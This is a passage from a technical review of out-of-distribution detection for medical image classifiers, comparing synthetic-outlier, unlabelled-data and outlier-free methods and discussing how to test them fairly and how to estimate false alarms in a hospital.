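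On the unbalanced CIFAR-100, VMF-GOS had an average AUROC of 77.1% over six test sets, compared with 72.9% for outlier exposure with real images. Its false-alarm rate when detecting 95% of outliers was 62.0%, compared with 68.9%. But most of the AUROC gain came from the house-number test, where VMF-GOS scored 98.4% and outlier exposure scored 77.6%. Without that test, the averages are 72.8% and 72.0%. VMF-GOS was much better on the LSUN scenes (89.5% against 77.1%) and slightly better on CIFAR-10 images (63.7% against 62.2%), but worse on textures and the Places365 scenes.

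The method also uses ODIN's pixel changes at test time. When Peng and colleagues replaced ODIN with the plain energy score, the average fell to 70.3%, so the synthetic outliers account for only part of its advantage. VMF-GOS classified the known images much better, with 51.0% accuracy against 39.0%, though it includes a separate correction for unequal class sizes.

### Turning samples into pictures

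A doctor can't look at a virtual outlier and judge whether it resembles a real disease. In VOS, the virtual outliers also bypass the layers that extract features from images, so those layers aren't trained on unfamiliar images. Generated images avoid both problems.

Most recent methods use a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. It generates a picture by starting with random noise and removing a little at a time. Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion, which was trained on five billion captioned images, also take a vector computed from a written description and use it to steer each step towards a matching picture.

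Describing something unknown in a text prompt is hard, so Du, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dream the Impossible*, change the prompt's vector instead of its words. Their method, Dream-OOD, trains an image encoder to place each ID image near the vector for its class name. It then finds images at the edge of a class and samples new vectors around them, as NPOS does. Stable Diffusion turns each new vector into a picture. An outlier made from the class "hen" might look partly like a hen but have the wrong shape or texture.

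Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila (2024) argue in *Non-Linear Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that a vector at the edge of the encoder's data may not be at the edge of the vectors that the generator turns into hens. Their method, NCIS, uses the generator to find the vector that best reproduces each training image. It then fits a more flexible distribution than a Gaussian to each class's vectors. *BOOD* (2025) instead pushes the vectors of ID images across the classifier's decision boundary, then generates pictures from them.

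Small changes to these vectors can still have unpredictable effects. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *GOOD* that some of the resulting images lose all connection with the class, while others are indistinguishable from ID images. Their method changes the image as it forms and leaves the description unchanged. At each denoising step, it uses the classifier to find pixel changes that would raise the energy, or increase the distance to the nearest training images in feature space, and the generator moves the image that way. They combined 25 step-size settings to get both mild and extreme outliers, and generated 23,000 images in total.

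The table compares these methods on ImageNet-100, using a smaller network than the CLIP model in the NPOS experiments. The test outliers were plants, two sets of scenes, and textures. An outlier is "missed" if the detector accepts it as ID at the threshold where it accepts 95% of ID images.

| Method | Source of outliers | Outliers missed (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | None | 48.7 | 89.5 |
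| Nearest-neighbour distance | None | 41.4 | 91.2 |
| VOS | Feature space | 49.0 | 90.0 |
| NPOS | Feature space | 44.0 | 89.0 |
| Dream-OOD | Generated images | 38.8 | 92.0 |
| BOOD | Generated images | 35.4 | 92.4 |
| NCIS | Generated images | 33.9 | 93.3 |
| GOOD, energy score | Generated images | 30.8 | 92.8 |
| GOOD, combined score | Generated images | 17.7 | 96.3 |

Neither feature-space method beat the nearest-neighbour detector, which needs no outliers. NPOS missed 44.0% of outliers here but only 5.8% with CLIP, so its success depends heavily on how good the features already are. Generated images did better, though GOOD's largest improvement came from a new way of scoring rather than from its outliers.

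That combined score uses energy and distance in feature space, and it gives distance more weight when the test images as a whole look different from ID data. This suits a benchmark, where outliers arrive in large numbers. In a clinic that sees one outlier among hundreds of ordinary scans, the test images as a whole would look almost the same as ID data, so the score would depend mainly on energy. The 30.8% figure is probably a better guide to what the generated images would contribute in such a clinic.

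*Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach, called SynOOD. For each ID photograph, a model that handles both images and text lists what is in the picture besides the main subject, which for a panda might be bamboo, leaves and a railing. An inpainting model, a type of diffusion model that redraws parts of an image, then gradually replaces the panda with these things. After each of three rounds, a classifier's energy score guides the next change. The result keeps the style and setting of the original but no longer shows a panda. Li and colleagues used such images to fine-tune CLIP for ImageNet-1K, and report an AUROC 2.8 points higher and an FPR95 11.1 points lower than those of existing methods.

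### What carries over to medical images

All of these benchmark figures come from natural images. The feature-space methods are easy to apply to scans because they need only a classifier and its training data, but medical datasets may be too small for them. VOS used 1,000 examples per class to estimate its Gaussians, whereas Anudeep and Sundaresan's retinal classifier had 846 training images for 16 conditions, or about 53 per condition.

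Sharing one covariance matrix across classes only partly solves the problem. With 300 training images and 512 features, the estimated Gaussian has no spread in more than 200 directions, so VOS would never sample an outlier that differs from the class centre in those directions. Sharing also assumes that every disease varies in the same way. A rare condition that looks very different from patient to patient would get a boundary that is too tight, and the detector might flag many genuine cases of it as out-of-distribution.

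More data wouldn't help if the features leave out the relevant detail. A classifier trained to tell an enlarged heart from a collapsed lung may learn features that contain little information about the ribs. An X-ray with a broken rib would then have almost the same feature vector as one without, and the detector couldn't separate the two wherever it placed its virtual outliers. This may be why fractures overlapped with the known conditions in Berger and colleagues' plots. As noted earlier, feature-space outliers also gave Narayanaswamy and colleagues' skin-lesion detector no clear advantage on unseen diseases.

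An image generator's training data limit which outliers it can produce, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Even with photographs, they found that Stable Diffusion struggled to make images with features like those in the texture test. Its training data probably include very few examples of any rare disease, and those may have come from web pages with vague captions. If prompted for an unusual chest X-ray, it might produce an image that looks convincing to a layperson but has impossible anatomy. Training on such images could help a classifier reject corrupted scans without preparing it for a real disease.

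Generated scans may also carry traces of the generator. Doorenbos and colleagues found that synthetic outliers biased detectors towards low-level image statistics, such as fine texture, and reduced this bias with suitable data augmentation. The generator's resolution matters too. On CIFAR-100's tiny images, GOOD missed 19.5% of outliers with a generator designed for 128×128 pixels and 25.7% with one designed for 512×512. A hospital could pass some ordinary scans through the same generator, with little change to their content, and use them as extra ID images. The generator's traces would then appear in both ID and outlier images, so the network couldn't rely on them to tell the two apart.

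A generator trained on the hospital's own scans would produce images with the right anatomy and scanner style. But if those scans show only known conditions, so will most of its output, and labelling that output as outliers would contaminate the outlier set. Guidance can push the generator towards rarer images, but these may not resemble a disease missing from its training data. Adding scans of rare diseases to that data would help, although the hospital could also use those scans directly as outliers, as Roy and colleagues did. The generator would then be worthwhile only if it added realistic variety to the few real cases.

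SynOOD's approach is particularly hard to transfer. Removing the panda from a photograph leaves an image that is no longer of a panda, but removing the nodule from a chest X-ray leaves an image of a healthy chest, which the classifier should usually accept. The developer would have to replace the nodule with an unfamiliar abnormality, and the items already in the image, such as ribs and a heart, are not examples of one.

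Someone also has to check the generated images. Almost anyone can spot a badly generated hen, but it takes a radiologist to decide whether a generated lung shows a known disease, an unknown one or no disease. Having radiologists check thousands of images could cost as much as labelling real scans.

### Outlier sentences written by language models

Text is more promising in one respect, because textbooks and case reports describe many diseases for which few images exist. A developer whose classifier sorts hospital discharge summaries by diagnosis could ask a language model to write summaries for diseases the classifier doesn't cover, in the same format and length. The classifier might learn to recognise the model's phrasing instead of the unfamiliar disease. Having the same model rewrite some of the ID summaries, with their labels unchanged, would weaken that cue. The hospital would need to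 run the model on its own computers or de-identify those summaries first. It would also have to check the generated summaries for contamination, since a realistic one might also mention a known diagnosis. A fair test would use real notes about diseases that the language model was never asked to describe, because the classifier could do well on generated summaries by recognising the model's style.

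## Finding outliers in unlabelled hospital data

A hospital's archive already contains real outliers, and a deployed classifier receives more of them every week. In *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022) argue that such data cost almost nothing to collect and often resemble the outliers seen in deployment more closely than a set collected in advance does. The data also include diseases that the hospital's doctors tend to miss, which a set of diagnosed rare cases would leave out. A hospital that trains on its own scans avoids most of the privacy limits on pooling data with other hospitals.

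The difficulty is that the outliers sit among a far larger number of ordinary scans, and nobody has labelled which are which.

### How ordinary scans contaminate the outlier set

Katz-Samuels and colleagues model the unlabelled data as a mixture of two distributions:

P_wild = (1 − π) × P_in + π × P_out

Here P_in is the distribution of ordinary scans, P_out is the distribution of outliers, and π is the share of outliers. The hospital sees only the mixture and usually doesn't know π.

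Suppose a hospital has 10,000 unlabelled scans and 2% are outliers (π = 2%), which makes 200 outliers and 9,800 ordinary scans. A developer who uses all of them as the auxiliary outlier set trains the network to reject the 9,800 ordinary scans, while also training it on labelled data to diagnose scans like them.

In theory, the network could still rank inputs correctly. If training weighted the two sets equally, p(ID|x) in Bitterwolf and colleagues' formula would be about 0.5 for an ordinary scan and close to zero for a clear outlier. The network would become less confident in its diagnoses of ordinary scans, but even less confident about outliers.

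Real training can go much worse, and Fukuda and Aizawa (2024) explain why in *Taylor Outlier Exposure*. A standard classifier is usually very confident about ID images, and the outlier loss is largest for confident predictions. If the three-class skin classifier gives an ordinary mole probabilities of (0.998, 0.001, 0.001), the outlier loss is 4.61. For an outlier with probabilities of (0.60, 0.25, 0.15), it is only 1.26. The ordinary images outnumber the outliers, and each one also has a stronger effect on training.

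### Capping the rejection of known scans

WOODS, the method that Katz-Samuels and colleagues propose, trains on the whole mixture but limits how many known scans the network may reject. It looks for a network that accepts as few unlabelled scans as possible while meeting two conditions:

1. The network rejects at most 5% of the labelled ID scans.
2. Its classification loss on those scans stays below a limit, which the researchers set at twice the loss of the original classifier.

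In the example, a network that rejects 5% of the 9,800 ordinary scans accepts 9,310. If it also accepts 50 outliers, the total is 9,360. Rejecting more ordinary scans would break the first condition, so the network can lower this total only by rejecting more outliers. The method therefore doesn't require labels showing which scans are outliers.

WOODS accepts a scan if its energy is below zero. Training replaces the counts of accepted and rejected scans with smooth functions, because gradient descent can't work with counts. Training also adds a penalty when the network breaks a condition, and increases the penalty if the network keeps breaking it.

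The method assumes that the ordinary scans in the mixture follow the same distribution as the labelled ones. Katz-Samuels and colleagues prove a guarantee for two-class problems, but its error term for limited sample size grows in proportion to 1/π, where π is the share of outliers in the mixture. When that share is 2%, the term is fifty times as large as it would be for a pure set of outliers.

One test of WOODS used CIFAR-100, with outliers making up 10% of the mixture. When the test outliers came from the same dataset as those in the mixture, WOODS missed 11.5% of them at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, compared with 18.9% for standard outlier exposure on the same mixture and 59.6% for the best detector trained without it. The original classifier's accuracy was 76.0%, which fell to 74.8% with WOODS and 71.7% with outlier exposure. A variant of WOODS with a small separate detection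 network missed 7.8% of outliers.

Shah also tried WOODS on the apple-leaf classifier and calls the method's assumptions the most realistic in that study. But the outliers in the mixture were photographs taken from other sources, not images from a grower's camera.

### Filtering and sorting before training

A developer could instead pick out the likely outliers first and train only on those. Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, do this with gradients. The gradient for a scan is the change to the network's weights that training on this scan would call for. Their method, SAL (Separate And Learn), works as follows:

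1. Train a classifier on the labelled ID scans and compute its average gradient on them.
2. Compute the gradient for each unlabelled scan, treating the classifier's own prediction as the correct label, and subtract the average.
3. Find the direction in which these differences are largest overall.
4. Score each scan by the square of its difference along that direction.
5. Set a threshold that 95% of labelled ID scans fall below, and treat every unlabelled scan above it as a candidate outlier.
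6. Train a detector to separate the labelled scans from the candidates.

Du and colleagues prove that the filter makes few errors if there is enough data, the classifier can fit the ID data well, and the mixture differs enough from the ID distribution. In the same CIFAR-100 test as WOODS, SAL missed 1.9% of outliers, compared with 7.8% for the better version of WOODS. SAL's classification accuracy was slightly lower, at 73.7%.

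These results also used a mixture with 10% outliers. At 2%, the threshold would let through about 490 ordinary scans (5% of 9,800) and at most 200 outliers, so at least 71% of the selected scans would be ordinary. In one CIFAR-100 experiment, the filter did better than its threshold implies, wrongly selecting 3.7% of the ordinary images, though it missed 30% of the outliers. At those error rates, the hospital would get about 363 ordinary scans and 140 outliers. Filtering would raise the share of outliers from 2% to 28%, but most of the scans used as outliers in training would still be ordinary.

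*Medix* (2025), whose name is unrelated to medical data, also uses gradients to filter a mixture, but with statistics that are less sensitive to extreme values.

*Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* adds a third option, discarding images that are hard to place. Its method, PSA, first trains on the labelled images alone and records their energies. It then adds unlabelled images with lower energy than 90% of the labelled images to the ID data under their predicted class. On CIFAR-10, unlabelled images with higher energy than 70% of the labelled images became outliers, and PSA left out the rest. It repeats the sorting after each pass through the data, then trains again with the final selection.

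On CIFAR-10, with Tiny ImageNet as the unlabelled set, PSA missed 13.1% of outliers, compared with 22.8% for the best earlier method. Without the discard group, it missed 20.5%. About 93% of the images it selected as outliers really were outliers.

That purity is due in large part to the unlabelled set, which consisted mostly of outliers. A hospital archive consists mostly of ordinary scans. If these had the same spread of energies as the labelled ones, PSA's CIFAR-10 setting would class 30% of them, or 2,940 scans, as outliers, along with at most 200 real outliers. A stricter threshold would reduce the contamination but discard more of the real outliers.

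### Softening the loss on confident predictions

Fukuda and Aizawa leave the mixture as it is and change the loss. Standard outlier exposure adds up −ln p over the classes, and this can be written as an endless sum:

−ln p = (1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …

Their method, TaylorOE, keeps only the first t terms. (The paper prints factorials in the denominators, but then terms beyond about the twentieth would be negligible, and the choice between 250 and 300 terms that it discusses would make no difference.)

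Cutting the sum short multiplies each class's effect on training by 1 − (1 − p)^t. With t = 20, a class with a probability of 0.15 keeps 96% of its effect, while one with a probability of 0.001 keeps 2%. Confident predictions give most classes tiny probabilities, so the loss has little influence on these predictions. The method assumes that most of them are for ordinary images.

Fukuda and Aizawa compared the methods on CIFAR-100 with different shares of outliers in the mixture. These outliers were random web pictures, and the test outliers came from six other datasets. The table gives the average FPR95 (lower is better).

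| Method | 5% outliers | 10% outliers | 50% outliers | 100% outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score, no outlier data | 74.7 | 74.7 | 74.7 | 74.7 |
| Standard outlier exposure | 82.3 | 78.0 | 57.8 | 50.1 |
| WOODS | 65.9 | 59.9 | 48.0 | 47.8 |
| TaylorOE | 61.3 | 50.9 | 42.8 | 41.5 |

With 5% or 10% outliers, standard outlier exposure did worse than using no outlier data. On CIFAR-10, which has fewer classes, standard outlier exposure with 5% outliers still lowered FPR95 from 33.4% to 28.1%, but TaylorOE lowered it to 11.4%.

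The best number of terms depends on the share of outliers and the number of classes. With 10% outliers, 20 terms worked best in one CIFAR-10 test, while 300, the largest number tested, worked best on CIFAR-100. Fukuda and Aizawa chose the number using validation data, but a hospital that doesn't know its share of outliers and has no labelled outliers would have little to guide its choice.

### Mapping an archive to find odd X-rays

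A person can also look for outliers, using software to narrow the search. Islam and Fleischer (2024), in *Outlier Detection in Large Radiological Datasets using UMAP*, searched three public X-ray collections. They used a network trained on ImageNet photographs to extract a feature vector from each image, then used the UMAP algorithm to place images with similar features close together on a flat map. Most X-rays fell into a few large clusters according to the direction of the view, and odd images often formed small clusters around the edges.

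In ChestX-ray14, the NIH collection, they found 92 side views among what should have been only frontal ones. In CheXpert they found small clusters of damaged images, including 107 with blocky patches, 88 with vertical streaks and 19 that were pure noise. For MURA, they mixed 100 known chest X-rays with the 5,106 images labelled "finger", looked at which images were grouped with the known X-rays, and found that two of the "finger" images were chest X-rays. Wollek and colleagues had used MURA as a source of outliers for a chest X-ray classifier, so an outlier set can contain in-distribution images even when it has body-part labels.

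This kind of map is better at finding misfiled and damaged images than at finding unseen diseases. Islam and Fleischer warn that features learned from photographs generally can't identify individual diseases. Features from networks trained on chest X-rays didn't solve the problem, and they also left the streaked images scattered among the ordinary ones. A small cluster may also just be images of one patient. One cluster in ChestX-ray14 had 47 X-rays, 46 of them from the same person.

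A reviewer could turn the map into a labelled auxiliary set in a few steps:

1. Map the archive together with the labelled ID scans, and start with small clusters that contain few of the labelled ones.
2. Add known examples of likely errors, such as knee X-rays, and check which archive images land near them.
3. Open several images from each cluster and record why they are unusual, for instance the wrong body part, the wrong view or a damaged file.
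4. Check every image in the chosen clusters and remove any that the classifier should diagnose.

The developer could use the recorded reasons to give each kind of outlier its own output. For rare skin conditions, separate outputs worked better than a single reject class.

Reviewers can look for outliers in a ranked list instead of on a map of the images. *Intrinsic Self-Supervision for Data Quality Audits* (2023) introduces SelfClean, which learns features from the uncleaned dataset without labels. It ranks images by how likely they are to be off-topic, duplicated or mislabelled, and its rankings agreed with expert checks better than those of competing methods. *Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation Benchmarks* (2023) applies SelfClean to skin images. According to *CleanPatrick* (2025), a person is meant to check the top of each list.

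Reviewers could also check SAL's candidates before training. If 2% of the scans are outliers, a reviewer who opens scans at random has to look at about 50 to find one. A reviewer who opens only SAL's candidates would have to look at fewer than four, assuming the error rates from the CIFAR-100 experiment.

### Evidence from medical images

*Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang, 2020) describes a hospital that updates its detector each weekend with that week's unlabelled X-rays. The method makes several copies of the hospital's classifier and assigns each copy a different diagnosis. Each copy then trains on the labelled scans and all the unlabelled ones, with every unlabelled scan labelled as that copy's diagnosis.

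A network learns this label slowly for most ordinary scans, because the labelled data contradicts it, but quickly for scans of a new disease, where there is much less to contradict it. Training stops when accuracy on validation scans starts to fall. By then the copies of the network should agree on ordinary scans and disagree on outliers, so the amount of disagreement serves as the OOD score.

On Cao and colleagues' medical benchmark, the method reached an average AUROC of 91%, compared with 85% for the best alternative. The average covers all of the benchmark's scenarios, so it doesn't show how much detection improved for unseen diseases alone. Half of the unlabelled images in the main experiments were outliers, far more than a hospital would normally see. Țifrea and colleagues say the method isn't designed for cases where outliers are particularly rare.

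In *Dual-distribution discrepancy with self-supervised refinement for anomaly detection in medical images*, Cai, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied a simpler task, separating healthy images from abnormal ones. They trained one group of networks to reproduce healthy images and another to reproduce healthy and unlabelled images. A region that the two groups reproduce differently is probably abnormal. The table gives the AUROC of their best version with and without the unlabelled images.

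| Images | Healthy images only (%) | With unlabelled images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, RSNA | 88.3 | 91.3 |
| Chest X-rays, VinDr-CXR | 78.2 | 85.9 |
| Chest X-rays, CXAD | 69.4 | 71.0 |
| Brain MRI, tumours | 94.2 | 97.2 |
| Retinal photographs, glaucoma | 86.0 | 93.1 |

The unlabelled images helped on all five datasets, but the gain on CXAD was small even though 60% of its unlabelled images were abnormal. If a disease is missing from the unlabelled set, neither group has learned to reproduce it, so Cai and colleagues expect detection to be no worse than with healthy images alone. *AMAE* (2023) also trains a chest X-ray detector on healthy and unlabelled images. Such detectors would flag known diseases too, so they don't show whether a diagnostic classifier can learn to reject only the unfamiliar ones.

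### Rare outliers, lookalike diseases and a changing hospital

The experiments with WOODS, SAL and TaylorOE used mixtures with at least 5% outliers. If only 0.1% of a hospital's scans are outliers, a set of 10,000 contains ten, and SAL's threshold would also select about 500 ordinary scans as candidate outliers. Collecting more scans would add outliers without changing their share.

Diseases that resemble known ones cause a different problem, because several of these methods treat a confident prediction as a sign of an ordinary scan. In Araújo and colleagues' retinal study, an ordinary classifier confidently mistook diabetic macular oedema for wet AMD. A confident prediction produces a small gradient, so SAL would probably not select such a scan as a candidate outlier. TaylorOE would reduce the scan's effect on training, and PSA might add it to the ID data as a case of wet AMD. These methods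 could therefore miss the mistakes that most need correcting. WOODS and Țifrea and colleagues' method don't select scans by confidence, so they may be safer here. On a near-OOD test that split CIFAR-10 into five known and five new classes, Țifrea and colleagues reached an AUROC of 89%, against 82% for outlier exposure with web pictures. However, half of the unlabelled images were again outliers.

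The outliers that reach a hospital can also change after training. Katz-Samuels and colleagues found that WOODS missed only 0.5% of house numbers in the test when the CIFAR-100 mixture contained house numbers, but 71.7% when the mixture contained random web pictures instead. Across five test sets, the average miss rate rose from 11.5% to 54.3%. Updating the detector regularly, as in the weekend scenario, would help only after enough of the new outliers had arrived.

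A change in the ordinary scans may be worse. Suppose the hospital's new scanner produces 3,000 of the next 10,000 scans. None of the labelled scans come from it, so the mixture contains 3,000 unfamiliar but ordinary scans and about 200 real outliers. WOODS could reject all 3,000 without breaking its 5% limit, because that limit applies only to the labelled scans. Even outlier exposure with a separate outlier set can make a classifier less able to cope with such changes. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), outlier exposure lowered accuracy on images with covariate shift by more than 10%. The hospital would need to label some scans from the new machine and add them to the ID data before retraining on the mixture.

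## Testing the chosen outliers, and comparing with detectors that use none

After choosing an auxiliary outlier set, a developer needs to know whether the network will flag outliers unlike those it was trained on, and whether it beats a detector trained without outliers. Many published tests show neither, because their test outliers are too similar to the training outliers or because they include only one of the two kinds of detector.

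### How a test can flatter an auxiliary set

The test set might contain the same diseases as the training set. Such a test would have hidden how little Araújo and colleagues' retinal network improved at detecting a disease left out of training.

The test outliers may also come from the same datasets as the outliers used to fit the detector. When Gutbrod and colleagues compared 24 post-hoc detectors on medical images, MDSEns reached an average near-OOD AUROC of 96.1%, while the next best reached 80.7%. MDSEns measures Mahalanobis distance at several layers of the network and combines the distances using weights fitted to ID images and outliers. Those outliers were not the test images, but they came from the same datasets, and Gutbrod and colleagues warn that the result may be misleading. On tissue slides, MDSEns almost perfectly detected cells from another species, scanned on a different machine,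 but it did much worse on a new cell type from the same scanner and institution as the ID data.

In *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) refitted the MDSEns weights with different outliers. The weights favoured early layers for tissue slides, middle layers for surgical videos and late layers for ImageNet photographs. Even two near-OOD sets for ImageNet led to different weights, so success with one set of outliers is weak evidence of success with another.

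Artificial anomalies cause a similar problem. *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues, 2023) tested a detector rebuilt from winning entries to the MOOD challenge, which train on artificial anomalies. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary brain MRI scans, the detector missed 30% of scans with a patch that had been artificially blurred, made noisy or changed in contrast, and 88% of scans with simulated spike noise, a fault that real MRI scanners can produce.

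Choosing settings on the test outliers also inflates the result. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, researchers deliberately used the test outliers to choose which feature directions the Mahalanobis detector should use for classifiers of ImageNet photographs. This raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but the directions chosen for one outlier dataset made detection worse on others. Similarly, a threshold that catches 95% of knee X-rays may catch far fewer chest X-rays with an unseen disease.

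Averaging results across different kinds of outlier can hide the weakest one. In *CLASP*, Islam, Bhandary Panambur and colleagues (2026) tested a detector on three kinds of outlier for chest X-rays. Its AUROC was 66.4% for unseen findings, 99.9% for children's X-rays and 100% for everyday photographs. The average is 88.8%, even though the detector is weak on unseen findings. Adding a second set of photographs with the same 100% score would raise the average to 91.6% without any improvement to the detector.

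A very simple detector can show whether a test is too easy. Vasiliuk and colleagues tested one that compares only a scan's histogram of brightness values with those of the training scans. It caught every brain scan from a different scanner and every scan with a glioblastoma, a type of brain tumour, while accepting 95% of ordinary scans. A neural network that does equally well on these tests may have learned nothing about anatomy or disease.

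### Separating training, validation and test outliers

A fair test needs three separate groups of outliers: one for training, one for choosing settings and one for the final measurement. A developer could proceed as follows:

1. List the kinds of input the system should flag, such as wrong body parts, damaged scans and unseen diseases.
2. Divide the patients into three groups, and keep all of a patient's scans in the same group.
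3. Divide the outliers by type as well. A disease used in training shouldn't appear in validation or testing, and images from one borrowed dataset should stay together.
4. Train on the first group of outliers, and use the second to choose the outlier weight λ, the OOD score and when to stop training.
5. Set the threshold on ordinary validation scans, for example so that it accepts 95% of them, and then leave it alone.
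6. Run the final test once, and report each kind of outlier separately.
7. Put at least one detector trained without outliers through the same steps.

Roy and colleagues divided their rare skin conditions in this way, and a hospital with few rare diseases can rotate the groups.

Dividing the data by patient matters even for ordinary scans. If one scan of a patient is in the training set and another is in the test set, the second will get a low OOD score because it closely resembles a scan the network was trained on. This makes the outliers seem easier to separate than they are. In other datasets, the equivalent of a patient may be a slide or a video. Gutbrod and colleagues kept each surgical video whole, using four for training, one for validation and one for testing.

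Some test outliers should come from the same machines as the ordinary scans, so that the detector can't succeed just by recognising the hospital.

Small test sets also leave a lot of uncertainty about a detector's true detection rate. If a detector catches all 20 test cases of a disease, its true rate could plausibly be as low as 86%, since a detector with that rate would catch all 20 about 5% of the time.

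### How many alarms are real

Detection rates don't show how many alarms will be false. Suppose a hospital processes 10,000 scans, of which 100 are outliers. Its detector catches 95% of the outliers but also flags 20% of the ordinary scans, so it raises 95 true alarms and 1,980 false ones (20% of 9,900). About one alarm in 22 is real, and the detector misses five outliers.

For half the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the system could flag only 95 ordinary scans, just under 1% of them. Even a false-alarm rate of 5% would produce 495 false alarms, about five for each true one.

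The share of alarms that are real can be much higher in a benchmark because benchmarks contain so many outliers. With 100 outliers and 100 ordinary scans, the same detector would raise 95 true alarms and 20 false ones, so 83% would be real. Gutbrod and colleagues' surgical benchmark has 427 ordinary test images and an average of about 25,350 images in each of its other test sets. At that ratio, more than 99% of alarms would be real. The AUROC would be the same in all three cases because it doesn't depend on how common outliers are.

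A hospital can estimate its own share of outliers by checking a random sample of recent scans. Whether 1,980 false alarms are too many depends on what the hospital does after each one. If a radiologist reads every scan anyway, they may only have to ignore the software's suggestion when there is an alarm. But the system would probably be unusable if each alarm required an extra reading or a repeat scan.

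### Post-hoc detectors on medical benchmarks

The case for using no outlier data depends partly on how well post-hoc detectors work. OpenMIBOOD, Gutbrod and colleagues' collection of 14 datasets, tests them on three classifiers. One recognises dividing cells in tissue slides, another identifies instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery, and the third is the Alzheimer's classifier described earlier.

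The table gives AUROC for six of the 24 detectors. Residual measures how much of a feature vector lies in directions where ID features hardly vary, and ViM combines this with the energy score.

| Detector | Tissue, near-OOD (%) | Tissue, far-OOD (%) | Surgery, near-OOD (%) | Surgery, far-OOD (%) | Brain, near-OOD (%) | Brain, far-OOD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDSEns | 91.8 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 98.5 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
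| ViM | 62.7 | 84.8 | 81.1 | 55.3 | 98.4 | 100.0 |
| Residual | 65.8 | 92.4 | 77.0 | 57.3 | 96.7 | 100.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 63.2 | 90.9 | 76.5 | 51.5 | 96.2 | 100.0 |
| MSP | 55.9 | 80.9 | 50.2 | 32.5 | 53.5 | 78.5 |
| Energy | 56.9 | 84.5 | 40.2 | 34.3 | 49.4 | 69.7 |

Detectors that used the network's features did best, while those that used only class probabilities or logits were often close to chance. Confidence can mislead, as it did with the surgical classifier. Its average confidence was 79% when it labelled ID images as graspers, but 94% when it gave that label to images of robotic instruments, which were absent from its training data.

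Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that features work better on medical images because these images vary less than photographs and medical classifiers usually have few classes. The features of each class may then form a tighter cluster. They leave testing this explanation to future research.

Far-OOD images were easier to detect than near-OOD ones for tissue slides and brain scans, but for surgical images they were harder for several leading detectors. One surgical far-OOD set shows bowel polyps, and nearly all of its images contain no instruments. The surgical classifier has a "no instrument" class and assigned these images to it with more confidence than it had for ID images. An image can therefore look completely different from the ID images to a person and still fit one of the classifier's classes.

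These results don't show what a hospital could achieve with no outliers, because the researchers tuned the detectors' settings on validation images from the near-OOD datasets. Krumpl and colleagues avoid this tuning with PRISM, which joins features from several layers into one vector and uses ID data alone to find the main directions in which these vectors vary. The OOD score is the Mahalanobis distance within those directions multiplied by the squared length of the part of the vector outside them. With the same settings throughout, PRISM had the best average AUROC of the post-hoc detectors they compared on photographs, medical images and industrial images.

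### Newer medical detectors that need no outlier set

*DIsoN* (Wagner, Saha and colleagues, 2025) compares each new scan directly with the classifier's training data. It trains a network to separate that one scan from the training images and counts how many training rounds this takes. An ordinary scan resembles many of the training images, so it is hard to separate, while an outlier usually takes fewer rounds. Random crops and flips help stop the network from memorising the scan.

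The hospital and the developer can do this without sharing images. In each round, the developer trains a copy of the network on the original data and the hospital trains another on the new scan. They then average the two sets of weights:

new weights = 0.8 × developer's weights + 0.2 × hospital's weights

The best version of DIsoN compares an image only with training images of its predicted class. Its AUROC was 83.9% for chest X-rays with pacemakers (compared with 77.7% for the best other detector), 88.0% for skin photographs with rulers (83.4%) and 66.6% for breast ultrasound images with text labels (61.0%). None of these outliers was an unseen disease. On OpenMIBOOD's near-OOD tissue slides, DIsoN averaged 69.0%, compared with 64.5% for the next best detector. But on the new cell type from the same scanner and institution, it scored 61.2%, behind ViM at 65.0%.

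DIsoN takes between 40 seconds and four minutes per scan. For 10,000 scans, that would be roughly 110 to 670 hours of computing.

Abdi, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories*, use a diffusion model without generating any images. They add noise to a scan in five steps and record the model's estimate of the noise at each step. They use the size of these estimates, and how the estimates change from step to step, to judge whether the scan resembles ordinary ones. This takes 55 milliseconds on a powerful graphics processor.

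Abdi and colleagues also provide a rare comparison with networks trained on synthetic outliers, including the corrupted-image method from *Know Your Space*. The table gives AUROC on classes absent from the ID data.

| Images | Diffusion model, no outliers (%) | Corrupted images as outliers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 89.6 | 89.1 |
| Skin lesions | 77.3 | 75.5 |
| Colorectal tissue | 92.1 | 71.2 |
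| Kidney cells | 64.6 | 83.4 |
| Average | 80.9 | 79.8 |

The averages are almost equal, but each method did much better than the other on one dataset. The comparison is also rough, because Abdi and colleagues copied the second column from the earlier work. They resized their images to 128×128 pixels, while the earlier blood-cell and colorectal results used 28×28.

For endoscopy, *DBMF* (Yue, Treanor and colleagues, 2026) combines Mahalanobis distance with a score that compares each image with written descriptions of normal anatomy. This method had the highest AUROC of the 12 tested, at 94.6% on the Kvasir-v2 dataset and 85.8% on the harder GastroVision. On Kvasir-v2, however, Mahalanobis distance alone reached 94.5% with the same type of network but only 84.1% with an older type, so the choice of network mattered far more there than the new method did.

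The endoscopy test treats healthy images as in-distribution and diseased ones as outliers, so it measures how well a detector finds disease of any kind. Yue and colleagues split the healthy images at random and don't mention keeping each patient's images in the same split, which may have made the test easier.

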